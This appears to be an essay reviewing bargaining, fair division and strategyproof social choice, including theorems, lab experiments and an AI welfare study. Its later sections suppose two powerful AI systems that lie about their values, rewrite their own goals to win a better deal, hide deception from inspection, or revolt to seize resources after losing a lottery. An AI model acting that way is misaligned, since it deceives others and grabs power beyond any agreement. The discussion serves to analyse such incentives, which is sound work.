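The main experiment had four versions, with 102 participants in each. One version showed only the numbers. The others added a chart whose areas matched the sum, a chart whose volumes matched the product, or both. Each version collected 216 answers to cases in which the rules disagreed. Without charts, 116 answers (54 per cent) favoured the product and 37 (17 per cent) favoured the sum. In each version with charts, between 145 and 165 answers favoured the product and between 24 and 38 favoured the sum. Guessing would have given each rule about 72. Even participants who saw only the chart that matched the sum favoured the product more often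 than those who saw no chart.

The answers without charts are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 answers without charts, compared with 85 to 100 with charts. Some participants evidently found the numbers hard to compare without charts.

Moore and colleagues also tested whether participants were simply avoiding inequality. Participants preferred the product to a sum that subtracts a penalty for unequal results, at every penalty size except those where the two rules always agreed. They also preferred it to the rule based only on the worst-off group.

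The study is good evidence that people don't think of the largest total as a compromise. It is weaker evidence that they think the product is the right way to decide, because the word "compromise" may suggest that nobody should do very badly. People might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good. The two rules also agree much of the time. They disagreed in less than 1 per cent of possible cases with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, and in about 17 per cent when benefits were drawn at random from 1 to 101.

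Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to language models. GPT-4 also favoured the product when the rules disagreed, but it often did no better than chance when they agreed. Smaller models were close to chance in both kinds of case. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

All the proposals had guaranteed outcomes, and the participants judged on behalf of other people. The study therefore didn't test whether people would prefer a compromise to a fair draw, or what they would choose if they were one of the parties.

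## Which arrangements survive lying and broken promises?

Each arrangement so far has relied on somebody knowing what Alice and Bob want, and on both keeping the agreement after they learn who benefits from it. Ngo points out that the usual way to find out another agent's utilities is to ask, and the agent can lie.

### Exaggerating under a weighted sum

Suppose the weights are 0.48 for Alice and 0.52 for Bob, and a whole cake is really worth 1 to each of them. If both are honest, Bob gets the cake. But if Alice exaggerates by 10 per cent and claims that the cake is worth 1.1 to her, giving it to her scores 0.48 × 1.1 = 0.528, which is more than 0.52, so she gets all of it. If Bob also exaggerates by 10 per cent, giving it to him scores 0.572, and he gets it instead. Nobody can check either claim by looking at the cake, so each has a reason to keep raising their claim.

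Rescaling both parties' reports to run from 0 to 1 would stop this lie, but Alice could still lie about how much she values one thing compared with another. Her true values are 0.6 for the cake, 0.3 for the pie and 0.1 for the tea, and Bob's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If their weights are equal, she gets the cake, he gets the tea and they tie for the pie. If she instead reports 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, her reported values still add up to 1, but she gets the pie as well.

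The plan to give all the flour to whoever can make more cake from it is even easier to abuse. Once the rule is in force, a party gains by understating how hard it is to provide cake for it. If Alice always claims that a unit of flour makes 1.2 cakes for her, she gets all the flour in every world. She then expects 1.05 cakes instead of 0.55, and Bob expects none. Ngo says that the plan encourages each party to overstate the difficulty, which might help a party that is haggling over its weight, but not once the rule is in force.

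### Misleading the other side in a negotiation

Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 1.1 doesn't change which deal maximizes the Nash product, but Bob can still gain by hiding his caution. Suppose they are dividing a cake, Alice is resource-linear, Bob's utility is the square root of his share, and neither gets anything without a deal. If Alice's share is x, the product x · √(1 − x) is highest when x is two-thirds, so an honest Bob gets a third of the cake. If he pretends to be resource-linear, he gets half. Either party can also gain by claiming to have a better fallback than it does, or by threatening to make the other's fallback worse.

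Ngo prefers procedures that each party does best by following. His simplest example is to let one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. This works well for a plain cake. Alice cuts it in half because Bob would otherwise take the larger piece, and nobody has to report a utility.

Having one party divide the goods and the other choose works less well when they value several goods differently. If Alice knows Bob's values, she can put the cake and nearly all of the pie in one pile, and the tea and a crumb of pie in the other. Bob values the second pile slightly more and takes it, so he gets goods worth about 0.5 to him, while she gets goods worth about 0.9 to her. He would do better by persuading her beforehand that he valued the pie at 0.5 and the tea at 0.3. She would then think she had to add 40 per cent of the pie to the tea to make him choose that pile, which would really be worth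 0.62 to him.

### Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when there are at least three options, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance either always follows the same person or has some option that can never win (Lederer, 2025, *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*). With two options, an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof.

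In 1977 Gibbard asked what becomes possible if the rule can use chance. His theorem has these conditions:

1. There are at least three options, and each party may rank them in any order, without ties.
2. The rule turns the reported rankings into a probability for each option.
3. If every party ranks the same option first, that option is certain to win.
4. No party can raise its expected utility by reporting a false ranking, whatever utilities lie behind its true one.

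Gibbard proved that only random dictatorships, with fixed odds for each party, satisfy all four. Lederer notes that the odds have to be equal if the rule must also treat all parties alike. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) proves a similar result for rules that may select a set of options instead of just one.

A random dictatorship gives Alice no reason to lie. Her report doesn't affect her chance of winning the draw, and it makes no difference if she loses. If she wins, she gets whatever she named, so she should name what she really wants.

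A rule that looks for compromises can reward lying. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a favourite option worth 1 to them and 0 to the other, and there is also a compromise. They agree to choose the compromise if both rank it second, and otherwise to toss a coin between their favourites. If the compromise is worth 0.4 to Alice, she should falsely rank it last, because the toss is worth 0.5 to her.

People can still gain by lying when they report utilities instead of rankings. Alice and Bob might agree to choose the compromise whenever their reported values for it add up to more than 1. If the compromise is worth 0.4 to Alice and 0.7 to Bob, honest reports lead to it. But if Alice claims that it is worth only 0.2 to her, the total falls to 0.9 and she gets the coin toss, which she prefers.

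Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that this difficulty is general. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) states his theorem for three or more options and parties who maximise expected utility. Any strategyproof rule that meets a weak efficiency condition must be a random dictatorship, even if it can use all information about the parties' utilities. This is the strongest technical argument for a lottery over whose values rule, because under any other rule the theorems cover, somebody will sometimes gain by lying.

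### When the theorems don't apply

Both theorems assume that the parties might want almost anything. If everyone knows that Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, the two can agree to take half each without reporting their preferences, so neither has an opportunity to lie. The theorems rule out such fixed agreements only where the parties might all prefer the same other outcome. They therefore support a lottery less strongly for dividing a cake than for deciding a future in which nobody can predict what the parties will want.

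The theorems also take the probabilities as given. If Alice and Bob bargain over the odds, each has a reason to bluff about how well they would do without a deal, just as they would when bargaining over weights or shares.

Bargaining after the odds are set also causes trouble, because a party can gain by lying. On the island, Alice and Bob would both rather plant coffee, worth 0.8 to each, than toss a coin, worth 0.5. Suppose Alice claims that coffee is worth only 0.5 to her. If they maximise the Nash product using her false report, with the toss as the fallback, they plant coffee on about 81 per cent of the island and keep the rest as farmland. Her true utility rises from 0.8 to about 0.84, while Bob's falls from 0.8 to 0.65.

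Ngo likes deciding votes by drawing one ballot at random because this encourages people with different aims to switch their votes to a compromise. But he notes that it also encourages them to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions. Such a draw is strategyproof unless it serves as a fallback for negotiations.

### What honesty costs

If Alice and Bob do not negotiate, the draw does not select the coffee even though both would prefer it. Brandt reports a further part of Hylland's theorem, which shows that this loss is unavoidable. If a strategyproof rule must be fully efficient (never missing a chance to help one party without hurting another), the same party must always decide.

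Ties in a party's preferences create more waste. If Alice wins and doesn't care whether the rocky part of the island has trees, but Bob does, it seems wasteful not to let him decide about the rocks. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no general way of extending random dictatorship to parties with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker standard of strategyproofness.

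A random dictatorship can also go against almost everyone. If 999 people want one option and one person wants another, that person's choice wins one time in a thousand, even if everyone else ranks it last. Lederer looks for rules that avoid this by protecting only against lies from people with certain kinds of utility function. One of his rules chooses an option for certain if all but k people rank it first, and otherwise draws a person at random.

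When k is 1, people have no reason to lie if their second choice is worth at most half as much to them as their first, on a scale where their worst option is worth 0. When k is 9, it must be worth at most a tenth as much. Lederer also proves that if people may be almost indifferent between their two best options, an efficient rule that gives them no reason to lie can't be much more decisive than a random dictatorship. His rule doesn't help Alice and Bob, because k must be less than half the number of people. With two people, k is 0 and the rule is an ordinary random dictatorship.

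### A test with AI systems

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines the same trade-off for an AI system whose decisions affect many people. In the paper's model, the system repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option has measurable features, such as a patient's age in a decision about who gets a kidney, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. This linearity differs from that of resource-linear utility because a feature can itself be a curved function, such as the square root of a share.

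A list of numbers called the system's impact summarises everything the system does. It records how the system's choices differ, on average, from choosing between the options at random. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers. The possible impacts form a solid with flat sides, so a weighted sum of everyone's welfare is usually highest at a corner, as it was with the cake. But many of these corners are compromises, like the one where Alice gets the cake and Bob gets the tea.

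In this model a random dictatorship is strategyproof and respects unanimity. It is not the only such rule, since Wojtowicz and colleagues note that linear utilities are too narrow a class for Gibbard's theorem to apply. A separate majority vote on each choice is also strategyproof, because welfare is added up choice by choice and a false vote on one choice cannot help with another. This is a useful alternative for large groups, but it helps Alice and Bob little, because they would tie on everything they disagreed about.

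Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the odds of the draw, the lottery can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare for some sets of preferences. The proof requires at least two dimensions of impact and more than one person whose welfare counts. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

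If 99 people each gain 1 from option A and one person gains 10,000 from option B, choosing B gives a total of 10,000. A fair draw among the 100 people selects A 99 times in 100, so its expected total is about 198, or 2 per cent of the best result.

For two parties, how bad this looks depends on which outcome counts as zero. If zero is each party's worst result, a fair toss still achieves at least half of the best total, and a fair draw among a hundred people achieves at least a hundredth. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead set zero at a random choice between the two options, so the same toss for the cake achieves none of the possible gain on their scale.

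Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the welfare lost under random dictatorship from people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models (the last from 2,387 people). In all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, because there was no pattern of a few people with intense preferences opposing many with mild ones. Some people in the language-model data were still worse off than they would have been with random answers, both under random dictatorship and under the rule that maximizes total welfare.

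A designer can protect such people by maximising the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum welfare. For Alice and Bob, this would prevent the weighted sum from giving everything to one of them. But if the guarantee is in units of utility, it gives people another reason to lie. Suppose Bob is guaranteed a utility of 0.4 and claims that a whole cake is worth only 0.5 to him. He then gets 80 per cent of it. A guarantee of 40 per cent of the cake itself would not have this problem.

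Something like this lottery may already be in use. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, this training has the same average effect on welfare as answering each question by picking one of those people at random and following their choice. If people always choose consistently and each has the same influence on every question, the result is a random dictatorship with a new draw for each question. This is more like 100 separate tosses for 100 plots than a single toss for the whole island.

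### When the loser has nothing to lose

A strategyproof draw can still fail after the result is known. Ngo objects that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to break the agreement, because keeping it brings them nothing. Even if Bob thinks the toss was fair, he may do better by trying to take the island.

Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability q and destroys a fraction d of the island whether or not it succeeds. A successful rebel takes everything that is left, and a failed one gets nothing. A resource-linear Bob then expects q(1 − d) from revolting. If he lost the toss and has nothing, any chance of success is enough to make revolting worthwhile. If he has half the island, he gains by revolting only when q(1 − d) is greater than 0.5.

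With d at 0.2, the chance of success that he needs depends on his share as follows:

| Bob's share if he keeps the agreement | Revolt pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 31.25% |
| 50% | 62.5% |

The same calculation applies to a weighted sum that gives Bob nothing. It also lowers the value of a lottery before the toss. If both expect the loser to revolt, they expect a fifth of the island to be destroyed, so the toss is worth 0.4 to each instead of 0.5. Parties who value resources linearly and were indifferent between the toss and an even split should now prefer the split.

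Alice and Bob could also keep the lottery but leave the loser something. For example, they could toss a coin to decide who gets three-quarters of the island and who gets one quarter. Each still expects half, and if a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the loser does better to keep the agreement. Threatening to punish a failed revolt would also deter the loser, but only if the loser cared about something that the winner could still take away.

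An even split isn't always safe either. If Alice is so strong that she would succeed 80 per cent of the time and destroy only a tenth of the island, she expects 0.72 from attacking, which is more than the 0.5 she gets from the split.

Ngo raises a similar problem about a compromise in which one party makes all the decisions but promises to take account of the other's interests. This could be more efficient than dividing up the decisions, since two parties acting separately may work against each other. But once one party has all the power, it has no incentive to keep its promise. Ngo expects both parties to hold on to some power even if this is wasteful, and compares them to countries that accept democracy's inefficiencies because they don't trust a dictator.

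### Building a successor together

A binding commitment would prevent the loser from revolting. People can sometimes rely on courts to enforce such commitments, but two powerful AI systems may have no court able to do so. One of Ngo's readers, crediting Tim Freeman, suggested that the two systems bind themselves through the kind of merger Dai had described, in which both watch a new AI being built and then hand over all their resources to it.

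The new AI could maximise a weighted sum, carry out a negotiated split or follow the values of whoever won a lottery. In each case the old AIs would have no means left to fight, as long as any lottery was held after the handover.

Ngo thinks this works only if an AI's goals are written in its program as a utility function. The two AIs could then combine their functions and check the result. But if an AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching somebody build a copy of it doesn't reveal its goals.

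He adds that inspection may not help even if the goals are explicit, because an AI might change them to get a better deal. In his example, one AI demands more cake because it gets very angry without it. The claim may start as a lie, but the AI could then change itself to make it true. Suppose the weights are 0.48 and 0.52, and anger at getting no cake lowers Alice's utility by an extra 0.1, with each slice reducing that loss in proportion. Getting the whole cake rather than none then raises her utility by 1.1. She gets the whole cake, as she did when she exaggerated by 10 per cent, but this time an honest inspection would confirm her claim.

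A reader suggested looking at how each AI was trained instead of its present goals, and thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess about another's original values. Ngo doubted this because an AI that is better at detecting deception would be dealing with another that is better at deceiving. The other AI's behaviour when it was less capable might not be enough to identify its original values either, since it is hard to tell a sincere change of goals from an improvement in hiding them.

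The reader also suggested that AIs might develop ways to reveal their inner workings to each other, each on condition that the other does the same. The reader compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly leaving some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off a radar warning, the spies could report that no attack was under way. Two AIs that could prove their honesty this way would not need a rule that is safe from lies.

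These doubts count more against some arrangements than others. A successor that maximises a weighted sum needs a correct description of both parties' values. A lottery doesn't, because the winner could keep all the resources and use them as it liked. Dividing the resources so that each party controls its own share doesn't need one either. But both the lottery and the division still need a way to make sure that the parties hand over what they promised.

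### Coin tosses in the laboratory

*Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) tested whether people would toss a coin to avoid a costly fight. The 180 participants were students at a private university in the United States. In each of 30 rounds, two participants competed for a prize of 100 units of experimental money by spending money of their own. Each participant's spending was multiplied by their strength, and their chance of winning was their share of the pair's total. One participant was four times as strong as the other in some pairs and 1.5 times as strong in the rest.

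In half of the sessions, the pair could also toss a fair coin for the prize before spending anything. The toss took place only if both agreed, and its result was binding. Participants kept the same partner for 15 rounds, then switched roles, from stronger to weaker or the reverse, and got a new partner.

In theory, the coin toss should work for two participants who care only about their expected winnings and are nearly equal in strength. If one is 1.5 times as strong, both should spend 24 in a fight, which leaves the stronger with an expected 36 and the weaker with 16. A toss is worth 50 to each, so both should accept it. If one is four times as strong, both should spend 16, which leaves the stronger with an expected 64, so the stronger should refuse the toss. The stronger participant should start refusing at a strength ratio of about 2.4.

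The results were less clear-cut than the theory:

| | Stronger side 1.5 times as strong | Stronger side 4 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted use of the coin | 100% | 0% |
| Actual use of the coin | 63% | 40% |
| Prize left after spending, no coin available | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Prize left after spending, coin available | 75.8 | 76.1 |

Having the coin raised the amount left after spending by 69 per cent in nearly equal pairs and by 39 per cent even in very unequal ones. When pairs with a coin fought anyway, they spent about as much as pairs who had never had one. The stronger participant usually started the fight. In the very unequal pairs, stronger participants refused the toss more often as the rounds went on, so their early willingness to toss may have come partly from inexperience.

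In the very unequal pairs, the stronger participant expected 64 from fighting and the weaker expected 4, so both would have expected more from a biased coin that gave the stronger between a 64 and a 96 per cent chance of winning. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that such a coin always exists when fighting is costly, but their participants could use only a fair one.

Because the result was binding, this experiment couldn't show whether losers would keep their word. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they would, with 198 participants of equal strength. After seeing the toss, either participant could reject the result and fight. The loser could expect 25 from fighting and nothing from accepting, so one who cared only about money should always have fought.

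Most losers accepted the result anyway. When every pair saw a toss automatically, 58 per cent of losers accepted it. When pairs could choose whether to toss, 61 per cent did. When tossing cost each participant 5 units, acceptance rose to 78 per cent, perhaps because people who were planning to reject a loss didn't pay for the toss. But only 26 per cent of pairs paid for it, so pairs in that version avoided a fight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when the toss was automatic and 41 per cent when it was optional and free.

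The experiment shows that people don't always break an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. It is much weaker evidence about a permanent decision over whose values rule. Each prize was worth one dollar, and participants had the same partner for all 30 rounds, so a loser could accept one result hoping that the partner would accept the next. The main analysis also left out the final round, because behaviour changed near the end.
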